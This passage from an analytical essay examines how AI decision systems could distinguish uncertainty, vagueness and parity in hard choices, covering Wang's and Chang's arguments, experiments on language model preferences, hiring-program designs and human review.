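The second objection is easy to answer, because the rule can cover every version of the fast route that is still on a par with the quiet one. The third matters more because, although the robot's owner may have the authority, she would have to answer the phone at every hard choice while the robot waited. Laitinen and Sahlgren end by suggesting that the robot might treat both routes as good enough and flip a coin, which seems sensible for deliveries.

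### Changing one's own objectives

Wang wouldn't count flipping a coin as resolving a hard choice. On his definition, an agent resolves a hard choice only if it goes from having no preference to having one by deliberating, without learning new facts, and changes in the process. If Sartre's student decides by deliberating to join the Free French, he has remade himself. Wang says that no known technology lets AI agents revise their objectives in this way. Some systems adjust their own reward functions, but they follow higher-level rules that people designed to serve human purposes.

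It isn't obvious why it should matter where the rules came from, since people didn't design their own capacity to revise their ends either, and their upbringing shaped how they use it. Wang answers that a person's revisions usually don't serve some higher authority's purposes. That is a real difference between people and machines, but it concerns whom the revision serves. A machine whose revisions serve someone else might still have gone from having no preference to having one.

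An agent may also be able to avoid a hard choice without making a commitment or adding objectives. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that under a mild condition, an agent who refines its values has some chance of discovering an action that is best on all of them. In the hiring example, the employer might look more closely at what "hiring A" could involve and realise that A with an experienced mentor would score 9 for productivity and 8.5 for teamwork. This option beats B on both criteria, so the weight no longer matters. A machine could do this search, and the employer would probably be satisfied with the result, although by Wang's definition the machine wouldn't have resolved the original choice.

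Wang is undecided about whether anyone should try to solve the Resolution Problem. A system that could change its objectives might end up with ones that people reject, and it would be harder to interpret. People may also want to reserve some trade-offs for themselves. But a solution would help in cases where no person is available and a random choice seems wrong. Wang adds that randomising breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and its choice, so an AI agent could be accountable for a hard choice only if it had resolved that choice. He admits that most philosophers doubt AI agents can be accountable at all.

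He also makes fair criticisms of how Goodman and Chang apply the theory of hard choices to AI. Chang doesn't specify which kind of AI she means, or explain why software that chooses for people must recognise hard choices when nobody demanded this of earlier programs. Goodman discusses only supervised and reinforcement learning, and wrote before ChatGPT came out.

Wang's remaining objection is that Chang defines hard choices by the reasons for each option, and no existing AI system responds to reasons. A driving program may always reject a route with an even chance of killing a pedestrian, but only because it ranks another route higher. This objection fits badly with his own Resolution Problem, which also holds machines to a human standard of deliberation.

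### Language models that call a choice hard

If you ask a chatbot whether Sartre's student should fight or stay at home, it may well say that the choice is hard and explain what each option has in its favour. Wang thinks his argument about optimisers doesn't directly apply here. A language model predicts the next piece of text. Its developers train it with numerical rewards, but those rewards score the model's answers, not the student's options. In Wang's view the model plays the role of a decision-maker, since it has no aim of its own to save money in Lisbon.

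The words "this is a hard choice" show that a model recognises a hard choice only if they track something about the options. A model might produce them just because people often write them about careers and elderly parents. Its probabilities don't settle this, because an equal chance of naming Lisbon or Barcelona could mean that the cities are tied, that the model lacks information, or that the choice is hard.

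Wang believes that choice behaviour alone can't separate these cases, but it can rule out equality through the small improvement test, which he uses himself. A model that labels the choice between A and B hard should also label the choice between B and A+, a slightly better version of A, as hard. It should rank A+ above A, and it should change its verdict when the improvement is large. If it did this with unfamiliar options, in either order and under different wordings, its use of "hard" would depend on more than the topic. Wang found no study showing that language models can identify incommensurable options. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have applied small improvements to a model's own choices in this way, though several have tested something close to it.

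*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models tested showed near-perfect completeness when choosing between investment portfolios. However, some models with high completeness didn't treat two identical portfolios alike, and most of the open-weight models, whose parameters are public, tended to favour whichever option came first. So a model can answer for every pair without having a preference based on the options themselves.

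Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models choose between every pair of 50 items, using four wordings and both orders. One task used dilemmas about whom a runaway car should kill. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues found that random noise around one ranking couldn't explain such cycles, and that a mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings, which weights each by how often the model seems to use it, ranged from 1 to 4.89 for the models and was 2.57 for human answers.

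These rankings may not be like the different weights in the employer's range, because mixed rankings can come from ignorance or error as well as from conflicting values. For example, it took an effective 4.86 rankings to account for OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two American cities has more people, although that question has one correct ranking. The models also had to choose every time, so the experiment couldn't detect when a model had no preference.

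In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine models which of two patients should receive a kidney, and in one version allowed them to flip a coin instead. People used this option across most of the scenarios, but the models rarely did, even when the option read "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". Some models had rigid priorities. Two DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, whatever the patients' health and drinking habits, and a rule like that never produces a hard case.

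Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on decisions by 132 people. The models began to express indecision, but in more than 60 per cent of the cases where they did so, the person had made a choice. They also missed over 75 per cent of the cases in which the person was undecided. Giving people the option to flip a coin does not show why they are undecided. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes indifference, which gives a designer flexibility, from conflict, which marks a moral difficulty, and a person might flip a coin in either case.

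Hosseini, Khanna and Xiyuan Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether four models from 2025 could recognise gaps in someone else's preferences. They gave each model a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. In some pairs neither bundle was better item by item, so the correct answer was that the ranking didn't determine a preference. The models gave that answer at most 20 per cent of the time, and usually not at all. They nearly always chose the bundle containing the person's favourite item, even when it held only that item and the other bundle held 20.

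In another task, the models were given a list of statements that a person preferred one item to another, and had to say how two of the items compared. When the statements didn't settle the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said so in at most 13 per cent of cases. When the question was multiple-choice and included "not enough information" as an answer, the model got all of these cases right, but its accuracy on pairs that the statements did settle fell from 100 to 33 per cent. The extra answer had made it more likely to call a comparison undecided, whether or not it was. The undecided cases also resulted from missing information about a person, which is what the uncertainty account describes, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can recognise parity.

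## How each diagnosis changes the design of a system

Even if software can't tell uncertainty, vagueness and parity apart, somebody has to decide what it should do with candidates like A and B. Suppose an employer commissions three hiring programs, one for each explanation. All three get the same scores and the same range of weights, from 0.4 to 0.6.

### Three programs for one vacancy

The first program assumes uncertainty, so it treats the weight as an unknown fact. It assigns every weight in the range the same probability, which gives A and B an expected score of 6.5 each. It then calculates whether investigating before choosing is worthwhile.

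Knowing the weight would be worth 0.2 points, but real evidence is rarely that good. Suppose the employer could use a study of past hires to judge whether the weight is above or below 0.5, and such studies are right three times in four. Following the study would raise the expected score from 6.5 to 6.6, so it is worth doing only if its cost is equivalent to less than 0.1 points. For A+ and B, the same study is worth only 0.005 points, because even a result in B's favour would put B ahead by 0.01. The program should therefore hire A+ straight away.

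The second program is designed for vagueness, so someone with authority has to fix what "better hire" will mean. Suppose the firm's board announces a weight of 0.52 before anyone applies, and the program uses it for every applicant. A then beats B by 6.60 to 6.44. The timing matters because a manager who had already seen the scores could get B hired by announcing 0.48. The board can change the weight later, but only for new vacancies.

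The third program assumes parity. It compares the candidates at both ends of the range and finds B ahead by 0.8 at one end and A ahead by 0.8 at the other. It reports a hard case, lists what each candidate is better at, and leaves the decision to the hiring committee.

| | Uncertainty | Vagueness | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | investigates if that is cheap enough, then takes the higher expected score | hires A | reports a hard case |
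| A+ against B | hires A+ | hires A+ | reports a hard case |
| A+ against A | hires A+ | hires A+ | hires A+ |
| What people contribute | information about the weight | one standard for every vacancy | a decision in each hard case |

### Giving a case the wrong treatment

The third program would report the clinic's choice between surgery and monitoring as a hard case. The patient might commit to surgery because she sees herself as someone who confronts problems directly, and then learn that her tumour had hardly grown. A scan could have spared her the operation. The second program wouldn't help her either. A hospital can define a "small" tumour as one under two centimetres and monitor all of those, but some of them will still grow fast.

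The social media platform could make the opposite mistake. If its engineers think that "harassment" has a hidden boundary, they may pay moderators to label thousands more messages to find it. The labels will show how moderators use the word on average, and the engineers may then enforce that average as a rule that nobody chose or told the users about. Leaving each case to the commitment of whichever moderator handles it would be worse, because two users who each sent seven sneering replies could get different penalties.

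If A and B are on a par, the uncertainty program may leave the post empty while it searches for a correct weight that doesn't exist. The vagueness program fills the post, but at a weight of 0.52 it picks A over B every time. A firm that uses this program to fill ten posts from similar pairs will hire ten productive people who are bad at working together.

The interviewer in *Ruth Chang*, published in early 2026 by Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, objects that a forced ranking does little harm because it matters only in hard cases, where neither option is worse. Chang answers by comparing the program to well-meaning parents who choose your career, your spouse and the city you live in. Even if none of their choices were bad, you would be living the life they had in mind for you.

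The comparison suits an app that chooses careers better than it suits a hiring program, because a firm that hires A instead of B isn't giving up a life it could have led. Scale is a better reason to worry about hiring. If every firm in an industry bought the same program with the same weight, people like B might never get a job in that industry, although none of them is a worse hire than A. But firms could prevent this by drawing a new weight at random for each vacancy, which wouldn't require anyone to commit to anything.

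### Three checks and their limits

No test shows whether a hard decision comes from uncertainty, vagueness or parity, but a designer can rule out some ways of handling it. She should first ask each decision-maker separately, because a firm disagreement between two managers can look like one hard case. Then she can run three checks.

1. **Would more data settle it?** Name a finding and write down which option each possible result would favour. In the clinic, fast growth favours surgery and slow growth favours monitoring. If nobody can name such a finding, they may have overlooked one, and epistemicists would say that the deciding fact exists but can't be discovered.
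2. **Would an agreed definition settle it?** Ask the people with authority to write a definition without seeing the options, then apply it and see whether anyone still objects. If nobody does, the definition may have answered the question, or people may have stopped caring about it. If somebody does, the word may still be vague, because a user can ask what he deserves however the platform defines "harassment".
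3. **Does a small improvement settle it?** Improve one option slightly, make sure that people notice, and compare again. If the improvement settles the choice, the options were probably equal or very close. If it takes a large improvement, such as raising A's teamwork score to 5.4, this counts against equality, but it doesn't tell us whether the cause is ignorance, vagueness or parity.

If none of the checks settles the case, the designer can treat it as a case of parity, but only by elimination. The options might instead be incomparable, or everyone might have missed the relevant fact.

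Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, suggests that a system could look for signs of parity directly. It would flag a choice when the values differ in kind, neither option is better on every relevant dimension, and the data fit several equally good explanations of what the person wants. The first two signs are too common to be much use. The liver policy that prevents 100 deaths for one extra kilometre of transport shows both, yet it is obviously better than the alternative. The third sign also appears whenever a system has too little data about its user.

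A designer who can't tell which explanation is right can compare how serious each mistake would be. A needless scan is usually a much less serious mistake than a needless operation, so the clinic should look for data first. Inconsistent penalties would hurt the platform more than a slightly arbitrary line would, so it should start with a definition.

### Scoring rules that have to agree

To identify hard choices, Wang proposes an ensemble, a system that combines several models. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person torn between options to a jury in which each juror has one permissible ranking. Wang replaces the jurors with scoring rules:

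1. The designers write several rules, each with its own exact weights. Each rule is one permissible way to balance the objectives.
2. Every rule scores all the options.
3. If every rule puts the same option first, the system prefers that option.
4. If every rule gives a tie, the system is indifferent.
5. If the rules put different options first, the system reports a hard choice.

Ordinary ensembles decide by a vote of their models. With weights of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.58, two of the three rules favour A, so A would win the vote and be hired. Wang's system would report a hard choice because the rules disagree.

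Robust optimisation, another engineering method, typically selects the option with the best worst-case score. Between 0.4 and 0.6, A+'s lowest score is 6.16 and B's is 6.20, so this method would select B. Wang points out that robust optimisation assumes there is a correct set of weights that nobody knows, whereas the ensemble assumes there isn't one. However, this difference in interpretation doesn't change the ensemble's output.

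Wang presents the ensemble as a conceptual proposal, hasn't tested it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single rule. The description also doesn't say how to handle some combinations of results. For example, with weights of 0.5 and 0.6, one rule ties A with B and the other prefers A, so the rules neither agree nor put different candidates first. The designer could reasonably rank A higher, since no rule favours B.

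The range of weights determines how often such a system refers decisions for review. Suppose that applicants' scores for productivity and teamwork are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. A range from 0.4 to 0.6 then leaves about one pair in eight unranked, and a range from 0.45 to 0.55 about one pair in sixteen. An employer could therefore halve the number of reviews by narrowing the range, and the program's output would not show that she did it to save money.

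### What makes current systems ask for help

Many systems already abstain or pass cases to people. The simplest method is a confidence threshold, where a program answers only if its confidence is high enough. Suppose the hiring program's threshold is 70 per cent, and every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally likely. A has a 50 per cent chance of being better than B, and A+ has about a 62 per cent chance, so the program passes both comparisons to a person.

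A candidate with 9 for productivity and 5 for teamwork has an 86 per cent chance of being better than B, so the program hires her without human review. But if the range represents parity, she is also on a par with B, because B is ahead at weights below 0.429. The threshold therefore misses some hard cases and flags some that aren't hard, such as an applicant whose test results are missing.

Other systems learn when to defer by training on records of how often the model and a human expert were each right. They hand a case to the expert when they estimate that the expert is more likely to be right. This works for reading X-rays, where a later biopsy can show who was right. But if two options are on a par, neither is better than the other, so there is no right choice for the expert to pick more often than the model.

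A third signal is *entropy*, which measures how evenly a system spreads its probabilities over the possible choices. It is high for a 50/50 split and low for a 10/90 split. Wang rejects it as a sign of hard choices because ignorance and equality can also produce an even split.

A developer could ask a language model the same question many times and refer the question to a person if the answers differed, but the answers may rarely differ. Dickerson and colleagues put 14 kidney-allocation choices to each model 60 times. Between 0.24 and 6.19 per cent of a model's answers went against the majority choice, compared with 17.31 per cent of people's answers. At 0.24 per cent, only about two of a model's 840 answers go against the majority, so the developer would hardly ever refer a question. The human figure measures disagreement between people, however, so each person might have been as consistent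 as the models.

In experiments by Dickerson and colleagues and by Hosseini and colleagues, models that were given an explicit way to abstain often did so in the wrong cases. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Neither experiment could have shown that a model abstains because of parity.

The value of information is a more principled trigger. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the marginal value of an AI system's information as what it adds to a decision beyond what the person already knows. An AI system can become more accurate without helping an expert if it only gets better at detecting things she can already see.

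The same reasoning determines when a program should refer a decision to a person. The uncertainty program should do so when she has information it lacks and that information would improve the decision enough to justify the effort of consulting her. But if A and B are on a par and the committee has seen only the program's data, the committee has no information to add, and a program that followed this rule would never consult it. According to Chang, this is exactly when a person has to decide, because the choice requires her commitment.

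### A fourth answer and what follows it

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang lists the usual ways of involving people in a machine's decisions. For example, a person may have to launch a weapon, have the power to cancel a strike, or supply the weights for a formula. She proposes that a machine should be able to report that two options are on a par, as well as that one is better than, worse than or as good as the other. When it reports parity, it should stop and wait for human input.

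*The Parity Model*, from the Oxford Faculty of Law, describes how this would work in recruitment. The system flags a hard choice, and the hiring committee clarifies which values matter most in the situation. The committee's answer helps decide who gets the job and shapes the algorithm from then on. Chang thinks traditional rule-based software might work well here, because people can program the criteria into it. This fits her view, reported by the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, that aligned AI would have to process values directly and be "small".

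The faculty's account doesn't say how the committee's answer should change later rankings. Suppose the committee commits to teamwork and hires B. The program could respond in at least two ways:

- It could narrow the range of weights to, say, 0.4 to 0.47. B then beats both A and A+ at every weight.
- It could keep the original range and, whenever two candidates are unranked, choose the one with the higher teamwork score.

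Suppose that B's twin, who has the same scores as B, competes for the next post with someone who has 9 for productivity and 5.2 for teamwork. The narrower range leaves these two unranked as well, so the first version refers the choice to the committee again, while the second selects B's twin without consulting it. The first version also now ranks B above A, although the committee never said that B was better. The second can report that A and B are on a par and that the firm's commitment favours B. That report is more accurate, but the second version may apply the commitment to cases the committee never considered.

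In either version, the program should record the committee's reason as well as its choice. The choice alone doesn't show whether the committee preferred an option or committed to it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of preference rankings in general. A woman who ranks her career above her relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and the ranking is the same in both cases. Since people can withdraw a commitment, a later committee needs to know what the earlier one committed to.

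### The Oxford project

Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes lead a project to build decision-support systems that recognise hard choices. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists it among its grants as "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model". The project is one of 20 that received seed grants of up to £200,000, according to Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*. The team includes engineers, a benchmarks specialist, a DeepMind researcher and the logician Kit Fine.

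The Oxford Faculty of Law describes a one-year project using simplified "toy" models. Besides the recruitment work, the team is prototyping an app based on a large language model. Users would describe a choice, and the app would show them whether it is hard, guide them through the values at stake, and help them identify possible commitments. Neither institution reports results, and none seem to have been published yet. A useful first result would be evidence that the system flags the choices between A and B and between A+ and B as hard, but not the choice between A+ and A.

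Villiger thinks such an app might help someone choose between medicine and philosophy. Talking to a language model might lead her to think of a reason of her own, such as wanting to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's well-being, or she might adopt one from the model's text. Villiger thinks the commitment is hers in both cases, as long as she recognises and endorses the reason. It wouldn't be hers if she asked the model which career to choose and simply obeyed.

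A model might suggest the same kind of reason to everyone. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compares the choices of people and leading AI models in ten conflicts between values. In three of them, most of the models' answers went against the human majority. In one of these three, people tended to choose honesty over equity, while the models tended to choose equity. People also answered this conflict the least consistently of the ten. An app built on such models could therefore push many users in the same direction when they are most open to suggestion. The developers could reduce this risk by making the app ask for the user's own reasons first and then give reasons for both options.

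Chang told Cherwell that making AI recognise hard choices will be expensive and require rewiring its architecture. She argues that if developers had built AI without a way to represent equality, they would obviously fix it. The analogy supports adding "on a par" as a fourth answer alongside better, worse and equal, but it doesn't show that this requires a new architecture. A hiring program can produce the fourth answer by comparing two totals. Language models may be harder to change, because nobody writes the models' criteria as a formula.

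### When a person has to decide

Cost and delay limit any design that waits for people. Wang thinks that handing every hard choice back to people would probably be as impractical in trading, healthcare and warfare as in a self-driving car. Wang thinks identifying hard choices makes most sense for systems that choose rarely and have time to wait. The Oxford Faculty of Law describes a related project, led by Goodman and involving Chang, that aims to help senior military commanders recognise hard choices in war games and in the field. Delay matters for this project because commanders in battle may not be able to pause and think, as they can in a war game.

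When time is short, people can sometimes make the hard choice in advance. A health service can spend months choosing between two liver-allocation policies, and the software can then rank patients within seconds whenever an organ arrives. But the health service has then fixed one standard for everyone, which is the response suited to vagueness, even if the original choice was hard for another reason. Some hard cases will also be unforeseen.

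A system that can't reach a person may have to choose arbitrarily, which is often fine for a delivery route. For more important choices, the designer can sometimes give the system a safe way to wait, such as keeping a patient under observation overnight.

A reviewer with 80 cases to get through may approve whatever the program suggests, in which case the review adds nothing. The parity program makes this slightly harder because it recommends no one, but a hurried reviewer could still pick the first name on the screen. The employer can vary the order of the names and ask for a reason before accepting a decision. She can also include a few pairs with an obvious answer, such as A+ against A, to check that reviewers are reading the cases.

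The order of options can affect people's choices even when they are paying attention. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* presented every scenario twice, once with the options reversed. Depending on the scenario, between 11.5 and 26.7 per cent of people switched to the other value. If reviewers behave like this, two applicants with identical records could get different decisions because of where their names appeared. An employer could show some pairs in both orders and send the inconsistent answers to a second reviewer. The inconsistency wouldn't show whether the first reviewer faced a hard choice or wasn't concentrating.

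Careful reviewers can also disagree without either making a mistake. If A and B are on a par, one committee may hire A and another B. But if both committees belong to the same firm, the unsuccessful applicants can fairly complain that it treated like cases differently. The firm could avoid this by publishing its commitment to teamwork and following it until it announces a change. In practice, this would look much like the board's fixed weight, but the firm would owe unsuccessful applicants a different explanation, because it couldn't truthfully tell them that they were worse. Dickerson and colleagues have a related worry that when a model always returns one answer, that answer can look authoritative and harder to challenge.

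This leaves the question of who may commit for whom. Tech Policy Press argues that companies and societies, like individuals, face hard choices. A company may have to decide whether it stands for teamwork or individual efficiency, and a society whether to prioritize the worst off or those who would benefit most. A hiring committee can commit the firm to teamwork if the firm has given it that authority. A single manager working on a shortlist probably can't, and neither can the company that sold the software.

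Authority is harder to establish when someone outside the institution bears the loss. A hospital can't commit to surgery on a patient's behalf the way she can for herself. A health service choosing between liver policies decides for people who may die as a result, so it needs a public mandate and a way for them to object, such as the feedback channels that Dobbe and colleagues recommend. Even then, a patient who loses out may see no reason to accept the outcome.

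In some cases it may be better if nobody has to commit. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome the gaps in responsibility that autonomous machines create. Suppose two patients are on a par for the only available liver. A doctor who commits to one of them may have to live with that choice for years, and the other patient's family may ask what gave her the right to choose. Chang would object to tossing a coin, but a lottery would spare the doctor that burden and give both patients the same chance.
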